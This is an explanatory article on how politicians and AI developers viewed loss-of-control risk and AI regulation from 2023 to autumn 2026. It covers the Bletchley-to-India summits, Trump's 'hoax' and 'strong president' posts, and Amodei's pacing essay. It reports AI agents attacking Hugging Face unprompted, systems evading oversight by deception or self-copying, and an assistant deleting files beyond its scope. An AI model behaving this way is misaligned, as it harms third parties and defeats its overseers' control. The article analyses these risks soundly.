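# How political leaders view AI safety regulation and the risk of losing control of AI

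## What loss of control means and how governments took it up

Political leaders disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, and about who or what should prevent it. In the autumn of 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked for slower development. President Donald Trump said that a strong president was the only guardrail the United States needed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which humans would always keep control of AI. By then governments had been discussing the danger for three years, and their emphasis had shifted from one summit to the next.

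### What the term covers

A working definition of loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus. Some require that people have no clear path back to control, while the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act leaves open whether they could recover it. Some require a machine more intelligent than humans, others only a sufficiently capable one. The broadest wording comes from a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. One is operating beyond the scope that the designers intended, which arguably includes a coding assistant deleting a file it was not asked to change.

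Stix and colleagues propose grading events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on those two scales, using economic damage as a proxy, and identified three degrees. "Deviation" is harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily and that does too little damage for US agencies to count it as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues concede that the scales are arbitrary and the boundaries rough, but the grades help in interpreting what politicians say. Someone who dismisses loss of control as science fiction probably has the strict kind in mind, while someone who says it has already happened is probably counting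 deviations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses levels, with ineffective corrective measures at level five. It forecasts that control would more often slip away gradually, through AI's growing influence on decisions, than in one sudden break.

Severe loss of control would require several conditions at once. The system would have to be able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, and it would need some tendency to use those abilities against its operators' wishes. Somebody would also have to put it where it could do damage, for instance by giving it access to cloud computers, bank accounts or a power grid.

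Misuse is a different danger, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. The system does what its user wants, and the remedy is to stop the user. Misuse can overlap with loss of control, since a person might deliberately release a system that nobody can afterwards shut down. Ordinary accidents, such as wrong medical advice or faulty code, differ from both because someone can notice the error and fix it. But Stix and colleagues expect that a simple malfunction in a system with sound goals could also end in loss of control, so the cause alone does not determine whether an event is an ordinary accident or a loss of control.

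An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still put people out of work, so job losses do not require a loss of control. Local opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI, is mostly about electricity, water, noise and land.

Politicians often answer one of these worries when asked about another, and reporting can blur them further. At a summit in England in November 2023, the entrepreneur Elon Musk said it was not clear to him that people could control something far more intelligent than themselves. In *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'*, a report for the British broadcaster LBC, Heren set this against a remark by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was more of a co-pilot than a replacement for anyone's job. Sunak's remark was about employment and did not address Musk's doubt about control.

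### Models, alignment and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label moves to newer models every few months. Officials need a more stable criterion for writing rules. In 2023 President Joe Biden's administration used the amount of computing power used to train a model. In June 2026 Trump's administration chose a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, to be measured by a classified test.

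Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it learns can differ from what they meant to teach. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin. Nothing during training had revealed this problem.

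Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI with little or no human involvement. It could make AI harder to control because people would have less time to find a fault in one system before a more capable successor inherited it.

Measures against these dangers are either technical or regulatory. Technical safeguards apply to the AI system itself and include testing it, monitoring it, and restricting who may use it or what it can access. Regulatory safeguards are legal duties on the developer, such as reporting incidents or passing an audit, backed by penalties. Companies can adopt or drop technical safeguards as they choose unless a law requires them, but a law that requires a test is only as effective as the test itself.

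Politicians use "guardrails" loosely to mean both technical measures and regulation. Biden's executive order of October 2023 (a president's directive to federal agencies, which needs no vote in Congress) told the Department of Energy to develop "model guardrails", meaning technical measures. PBS's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (2023), an Associated Press report, used the word in the regulatory sense when it described the whole order as an early set of guardrails that legislation could strengthen.

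### October and November 2023

Sunak (2023) raised loss of control publicly in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit. After discussing weapons, terrorism and crime, he said that in the least likely and most extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told his audience not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the developers themselves had given warning.

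Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how a government could write sensible rules for something it did not yet understand. He wanted the government to build the expertise to test models itself, because companies should not be left to assess their own. He announced an AI Safety Institute, now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), to do this.

Four days later, on 30 October, Biden signed his executive order. Harris and Biden (2023), in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, presented it as a response to hackers, faked voices and videos, discrimination, invasions of privacy and threats to workers. Biden said that AI "must be governed", recalled the voluntary commitments leading companies had made, and asked Congress to legislate. He said nothing about AI escaping human control.

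The order itself did cover loss of control. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined powerful "dual-use foundation models" by the serious risks they could pose and gave three examples. Two concerned misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and powerful cyberattacks. The third was the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

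Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Until officials issued guidance, companies had to include any results on whether a model could replicate itself. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report. Running at that theoretical speed, a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eleven and a half days.

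Biden said companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them. But the reporting section of his executive order only required companies to hand over information, and it gave no official the power to block a release.

The summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The governments distinguished "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and attributed both partly to a poor understanding of what frontier models can do. They accepted that serious, even catastrophic, harm was possible. They left each country free to choose its own rules and encouraged, but did not require, developers to be open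 about their plans.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, again put losing control of AI at the extreme end of the range of risks. He listed four results: a shared statement of the risks, an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an agreement between like-minded governments and companies to test models before release, and further summits. He also claimed that the meeting had shown a capability to control the technology. That claim went too far, because governments had agreed to describe and study a problem, and nobody at Bletchley had demonstrated a way to keep control of a system more capable than its operators.

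Heren reported that Sunak told journalists binding requirements would probably have to follow voluntary cooperation, once testing had supplied the evidence for them. Nick Clegg, then head of communications at Meta, thought talk of the end of civilisation was exaggerated and wanted governments to look first at faked content in elections.

### From Seoul to Paris

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments narrowed Bletchley's "issues of control" to a few behaviours that a laboratory can test for. Ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers agreed to work out common thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without mitigation. The UK government's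 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples: help in obtaining chemical or biological weapons, and an AI system's ability to evade human oversight by deceiving and manipulating people or by copying and adapting itself.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a pledge alongside the governments. They promised to explain which risks they considered intolerable and not to deploy any system if they could not keep its risks below those limits, as The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported.

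Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that aim. The order does not mention loss of control. Biden had also wanted American leadership, but his order treated building safeguards and persuading other countries to adopt them as part of leading, while Trump's treated the earlier policies as barriers to it.

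The third summit, the AI Action Summit, met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covered only civil uses of AI. Safety and security remained on the agenda, but the statement also called for a diverse AI industry, less inequality and help for developing countries. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union as signatories. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain said it declined because the text lacked "practical clarity", and Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* took the refusal as a hint that Britain was moving towards the US preference for innovation without regulation.

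### New names for two institutes

Computing drew that conclusion partly from an announcement in the same week. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* put weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse at the centre of the institute's work and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the work would not change.

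Kyle's own correspondence supports him on loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He cited Bengio's scientific report, admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of such risks, and said the country must not ignore them. The renaming gave priority to crime and national security but kept loss of control within the institute's remit.

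The American institute, which Biden's administration had founded alongside the British one, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would test models under voluntary agreements with companies and help resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The plan also covered covert malicious behaviour by AI systems, but in connection with those of America's adversaries.

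Observers disagreed about the change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Testing did continue, which supports MacKenzie's reading. On loss of control, however, Carvao's reading fits the wording better, because a focus on demonstrable risks gives low priority to a danger that has not yet fully appeared, which Kyle's letter had allowed for.

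### The first half of 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The Bletchley summit had "Safety" in its title, and the Paris summit had "Action". These titles are weak evidence of what governments believe, and the scientific work that began at Bletchley continued. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the second edition of Bengio's report in time for the Indian summit. More than 100 experts worked on the report, and its advisory panel had nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

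Trump signed another executive order on 2 June 2026, asking developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable new models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, places the order in a longer shift from AI safety, meaning bringing AI into line with human values, to AI security, meaning protecting it from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The briefing also notes a weakness of the voluntary scheme, that a major developer can decline to take part. A presidential memorandum three days later set stricter terms for the government's own purchases, requiring AI systems for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

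Researchers, meanwhile, still treated loss of control as an open question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026 by Singapore AISI, the counterpart to the British institute, has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk.

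## The case for national leadership as the safeguard

The Trump administration has set its AI policy without waiting for researchers to settle how likely loss of control is. The policy rests on the leadership argument, the claim that a country protects itself from AI's dangers mainly by staying ahead of its rivals and being well led. Trump made this argument most bluntly in September 2026. By then his officials had been linking the country's security to its lead in AI for more than a year and a half, and Trump added the idea that a good president is himself a protection.

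### From Paris to the order of June 2026

*President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the January 2025 order that replaced Biden's, says the United States must keep its lead in AI and strengthen its economic and national security. Vice President JD Vance repeated that message at the Paris summit less than three weeks later.

Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that conferences on new technology were often too risk averse. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and governments to avoid excessive regulation, which he said could kill the industry early. He also wanted AI to stay free of ideological bias and create jobs.

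He argued against regulation by saying that the United States led in AI because it had left developers free to experiment, and investment had followed. Forecasters expected companies to spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, and more than half would probably go to America. Restrictions, he argued, would paralyse a promising technology and give established companies an unfair advantage. He cited the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Small firms faced endless compliance costs or the risk of huge fines, he said, and some had blocked European users. He did not reject international rules altogether, but he wanted them to help companies create AI.

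The Washington Times (2025) quoted Vance as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but building power plants and chip factories would. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, praised the speech but included the caveat that Vance did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window". Vance described one danger in detail, which was misuse of AI by hostile governments rather than loss of control. In the passage transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, watch people and spread propaganda. He promised to block such efforts.

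The administration turned the speech's themes into a programme in July 2025 with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then the special adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. They described a race for global dominance, compared it with the space race, and argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan had three parts: faster innovation, more data centres and power supply, and diplomacy to spread American AI among allies. On the plan's website, officials described the United States as already ahead in data centres, computing hardware and models, and said they wanted to turn that advantage into a lasting alliance.

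The plan is less dismissive of danger than its language about a race suggests. Its signatories wanted the government to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology, and to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". The administration went further in the full text, available as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents. It admitted that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

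People who worry about loss of control start from the same admission, but the administration used it to explain why the armed forces could not yet rely on AI where lives were at stake. Its remedy was research, led by the Pentagon's research agency, into how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them withstand attack. It also wanted the government to test frontier models for national security risks. The administration was much less willing to support regulatory safeguards than these technical ones, though it said that states could still pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

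Two later executive orders also linked AI leadership to security. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed in December, Trump wrote that leadership in AI would promote security and "dominance across many domains". He was slightly more cautious in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the June 2026 order under which companies may volunteer new models for examination. He wrote that America led because of its talent and its refusal to burden the industry with regulation, but that advanced AI also raised new national security questions on which federal agencies had to act together.

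### Trump's statements of 13 and 14 September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. The next day, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump answered that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), a National Public Radio report.

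He left some room for rules in the same conversation. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, but did not specify whether he meant technical or regulatory safeguards. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said they were talking about things that would not happen. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also thought winning would itself help to address the risks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), he told reporters on the flight home that he would not play down the concerns, and he predicted "more good than bad" from AI.

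On Monday 14 September, Trump took a harder line in a series of posts on Truth Social, the social network he owns. He wrote that the only control or guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Acharya and Jackson reported in *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* that he gave the example of his administration stopping Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. By then, the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk.

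A president can order tests and enforce laws but is not himself a technical or regulatory safeguard, so Trump's remark makes most sense together with his claim about existing powers. On that reading, he meant that the government has the tools and needs only someone capable to use them.

In other posts that day, Trump called AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported. His description of the fear he was rejecting, which Agence France-Presse quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), included robots marching into cities. He likened the warnings to the investigation of his links with Russia, his two impeachments and climate change. In a post that appears in Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*, he argued that the people predicting disaster from AI had also predicted it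 from a warming climate.

The comparison with climate change is the closest he came to giving a reason for disbelief. It is a reason to distrust certain messengers, but it has no bearing on how AI systems behave. It also applies poorly to that week's messengers, because several of them build frontier models.

Trump also made an economic case, predicting that AI and data centres would drive more growth than oil, gold or the internet. He attributed the alarm about AI to America's lead over other countries and wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" In support, he claimed that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that Google was building in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, noted that he gave no source for Xi's announcement and cited no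 statement from Google about permits. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish sites.

Trump also claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. But China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, had warned that same weekend that AI threatened national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump's AI Message*. Chen might still welcome an American slowdown, so his warning does not refute Trump, but it does show that concern about AI extended beyond the industry's American critics.

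### How far his allies agree

On Tuesday 15 September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, interpreted Trump's use of "hoax". Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reported him saying that Trump was rejecting the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years. On that reading, Trump was dismissing the most extreme kind of loss of control in the near future, but not lesser failures. This fits what Trump said on Sunday better than what he wrote on Monday, which included "all other things bad".

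Johnson's own position was milder. He said on 13 September that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away", words that come close to describing loss of control. But he opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and he thought the country would also lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer, and proposed bringing their leaders together for "one big meeting". Superville and Tang observed that he gave no concrete steps for Congress. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, also expected officials responsible for cyber policy and for science to hold meetings that week about what to do next.

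Vance sounded less hostile to regulation than he had in Paris. He told reporters on 14 September that the administration was "concerned" and wanted to "regulate smartly". Hindustan Times also quoted him as saying that Americans should not be scared of anything. He said it felt strange that so many of the companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that it reminded him of a Trojan horse. He probably meant, as he had said in Paris, that restrictions favour established companies.

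Trump was suspicious of the same request for a different reason. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His suspicion is hard to reconcile with Vance's. If strong regulation would bankrupt the companies, they are not asking for it to gain an advantage, and a request against their own interest would normally be evidence that they are sincere. Vance's argument is stronger because it explains why the companies would make the request. It also implies that the design of a rule matters, since a rule that burdened only the largest developers would not protect them from small competitors.

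Vance's later remarks leaned away from legislation. On 29 September, the day Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks earlier, Sacks, who had moved to the president's council of science advisers, had told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission.

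Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was closest to Trump's view that the warnings were overblown. Trump phoned him on 14 September while Huang was recording a podcast. Huang put the call on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. Huang knows the industry well, but most AI developers use Nvidia's chips, and the company would lose sales if AI development slowed. Investors were worried that morning about chip demand, among other things, so Huang's agreement adds little independent evidence about the danger.

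These allies therefore differ on whether AI needs any new safeguards. They agree more closely that the government should not force American developers to slow down while China carries on.

### Why the government now writes "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump also signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order changing the federal government's name for AI. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, identifies it as Executive Order 14434, and Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but they need not change earlier regulations, contracts or presidential actions.

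Trump objected to the word "artificial". When he announced the Action Plan in July 2025, he said he disliked the word and suggested "genius" instead, according to TweakTown's *President Trump wants to rename 'Artificial Intelligence' to something else*. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A week later he called it "a fake word" and compared it with fake news, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In "artificial intelligence", the adjective means only "made by people", as it does in "artificial light". The White House's formal explanation was that the old name suggested mere imitation or automation of human thought, while "Super Intelligence" conveyed what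 the systems could now do.

In the order, Trump defined Super Intelligence as whatever existing law counts as artificial intelligence, so the name still refers to the same systems. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that recommends films seems to qualify. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects greater capabilities.

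Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses humans in every domain. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, used it in that sense when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". That month, the White House applied its own version of the term to America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services. In federal documents from after the order, "SI" therefore does not indicate how capable a system is.

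The order also affects how to read the word "hoax". Trump wrote in it that today's systems far exceed what the founders of the field imagined and are still advancing rapidly. Two weeks earlier, he had dismissed the idea that such systems could take over. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a technology can be both very powerful and safe. But the more powerful he says the technology is, the more he needs a reason to expect that people will keep control of it, and he did not give one in the order.

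### Four claims that the slogans run together

The phrase "Whoever wins AI, wins" and the posts about hoaxes and presidents are each short enough to cover several beliefs at once. Together they contain four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

One argument is that the danger is invented or exaggerated. The difference matters because an exaggerated danger may still need many precautions, while an invented one needs none. Trump made both claims within two days, first saying that AI would do more good than bad and then calling the fear of it a hoax. Evidence about how AI systems behave in tests and in use could settle which claim is right, but facts about China could not.

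Another claim is that a rival's victory in AI would be more dangerous than losing control of AI. This could be true whether loss of control is a real but smaller threat or never happens, because a rival could use AI that it fully controlled for war, espionage or coercion. But supporting the claim requires some estimate of both dangers. The Action Plan describes what America would gain by winning and does not weigh those gains against the chance that an American system would go wrong.

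Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, accepted that the risks were real, and he made the third claim most clearly: being first gives a country the means to handle them. Trump had just chosen him to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026) quoted an interview he gave to the Wall Street Journal on 3 October, in which he said that coming second would increase both "identified and unidentified risks", particularly from adversaries. "Being first will better enable us to address those risks," he added.

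Trump's remaining claim is that existing power and good judgment at the top are enough. This claim is about American law and the person in office, and doesn't depend on the race with China. He similarly argues that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. That argument applies better to misuse than to loss of control, because a prosecutor can charge a hacker or a negligent company but not an AI system that is already beyond human control.

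The claim that the danger is a hoax is hard to reconcile with the claim that the president is a sufficient safeguard. If there is nothing to fear, the country needs no safeguard, and a strong president deserves no credit for being one. Trump's boast about Anthropic has the same problem, since he could have stopped potentially bad things only if such things were possible. Clayton's remark also conflicts with the hoax claim. A defender can resolve the conflict by adopting Johnson's reading, in which only predictions of imminent extinction are a hoax and the president still has ordinary dangers to manage.

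### The argument at its strongest

The best version of the leadership argument therefore omits the word "hoax". It starts from Clayton's acceptance of risk and adds the claims about China and existing powers. Neither Trump nor his officials have set it out in full, but their statements supply the following premises.

1. Frontier AI carries real dangers, possibly including loss of control, but these are not so near or so likely that the government must slow development now.
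2. China will keep developing frontier AI whatever the United States does.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse for Americans than the dangers that come with an American one.
4. The leading country can handle AI's dangers better than a follower can, because it has the most capable models to study, the strongest researchers and the most influence over other countries' standards.
5. Rules or delays strict enough to reduce the dangers much would cost the United States its lead.
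6. Existing law already allows the government to stop an American company that is about to cause serious harm.
7. The president will recognise such cases in time and use those powers well.

Supporters of this approach conclude that the United States should protect itself by staying ahead in AI and intervening case by case, without new binding rules or a negotiated slowdown.

Premises 2, 3 and 5 together make the case against slowing down, and it needs all three. If China were willing to slow down too, America could do so without falling behind. If a Chinese lead were no worse than an American one, there would be less reason to race. And if some useful rules barely slowed American development, the country could adopt them and keep its lead.

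Premise 5 is weaker than its defenders suggest. Vance's evidence was that investment had flowed to a country with few rules, but America also has an unusual concentration of talent, capital and chip designers, which could also explain the investment. Trump named talent alongside light regulation in the order of June 2026. He also says America is leading "by a lot", and the larger the lead, the more precautions the country could take and still be ahead. A defender would have to reply that the lead is smaller or more fragile than Trump claims, or that regulation, once begun, would be hard to limit.

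Premise 4 connects winning with safety. Without it, the premises about China would show only that losing is worse, and a country can win the race and still be harmed by what it has built. The Action Plan offers some support for this premise, since the research it called for could give the leading country methods of control that a follower would lack. But the plan also admits that nobody understands these systems well. If that is still true when much more capable systems arrive, the leading country will just face the danger first.

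The premises about presidential power would have the same force if America had no rival in the AI race. They depend on each other, because a president needs both the judgment to recognize the danger and legal powers that reach the problem. They are also tied to one person in a way that the other premises are not. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes Trump promising that destructive forces would not stop AI "during the Term of President DONALD J. TRUMP". If the safeguard is a strong and smart president, voters would have to elect one every time.

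The rest of the argument depends on how large the danger in premise 1 is. If it is close to zero, the leading country has little to handle and the president has little to guard against, so premises 4, 6 and 7 add nothing to the argument. If it is very large, premise 3 fails, because a system that escaped from an American laboratory could harm Americans as badly as one that escaped from a Chinese laboratory. The argument is strongest when the danger is serious enough to need a capable government but does not outweigh the threat from a rival.

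## The developers' case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of the leadership argument. He wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and he thinks the world would be more dangerous if authoritarian governments built the most capable AI first. He disagrees with Trump about how near the danger is. In two essays in autumn 2026, he argued that American companies should already be slowing down, and the heads of several rival companies said they agreed.

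### Amodei's first essay

Anthropic had mostly asked for laws that made companies disclose their safety work, because it thought nobody understood the risks well enough to write more precise rules. Amodei gave up that position in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He called for mandatory tests by outside experts and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as aircraft have to pass inspection before they fly.

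On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough alone, and that companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He called this "pacing". Companies would keep training models, but they would take the time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would verify that they had done so.

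One reason Amodei gave for slowing down was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next generation. He wrote that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found some support for his claim about speed. Its researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and Anthropic kept much of the evidence secret for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para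 frenar la IA de frontera*.

The other reason was an incident in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei granted that the attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he worried about a swarm that was just as misaligned and more capable. In 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), he wrote, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

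The warning assumes that capabilities keep growing at the recent rate while alignment hardly improves. METR's estimate gives some support to the first assumption. Amodei wants companies to improve alignment, so if 2027 passes without the harm he warned of, that alone would not prove him wrong. He offered the dates as a personal worry, and they are best read as a rough guess.

Amodei also said that earlier calls for a pause, which go back to 2023, had made little sense to him because he thought nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people effectively, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. He argued that if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical capabilities, researchers could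 use the time to greatly reduce the risk.

### Three steps and who would have to agree

Amodei proposed three steps, which he called embedded evaluators, democratic coordination and global coordination. Anthropic could take the first step alone and promised to do so immediately. It would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Without evaluators, no company could tell whether a rival was keeping a promise to slow down, although evaluators do not slow development themselves.

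Under democratic coordination, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would require the cooperation of other companies and probably governments. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article by the policy specialist Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, explains that Amodei therefore wanted the US government to grant a waiver.

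Global coordination would include China. Sinha describes four levels of it, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. An intermediate level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modelled on the American–Soviet SALT agreements on missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the laboratories could solve this, but only if Beijing let them in as well. The early signs from China were poor. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

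### What the other companies said and did

Within two days the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had endorsed the essay. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that very advanced AI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. But he also said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much weaker remedy than Amodei's. It would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running on an unreleased model during an internal test.

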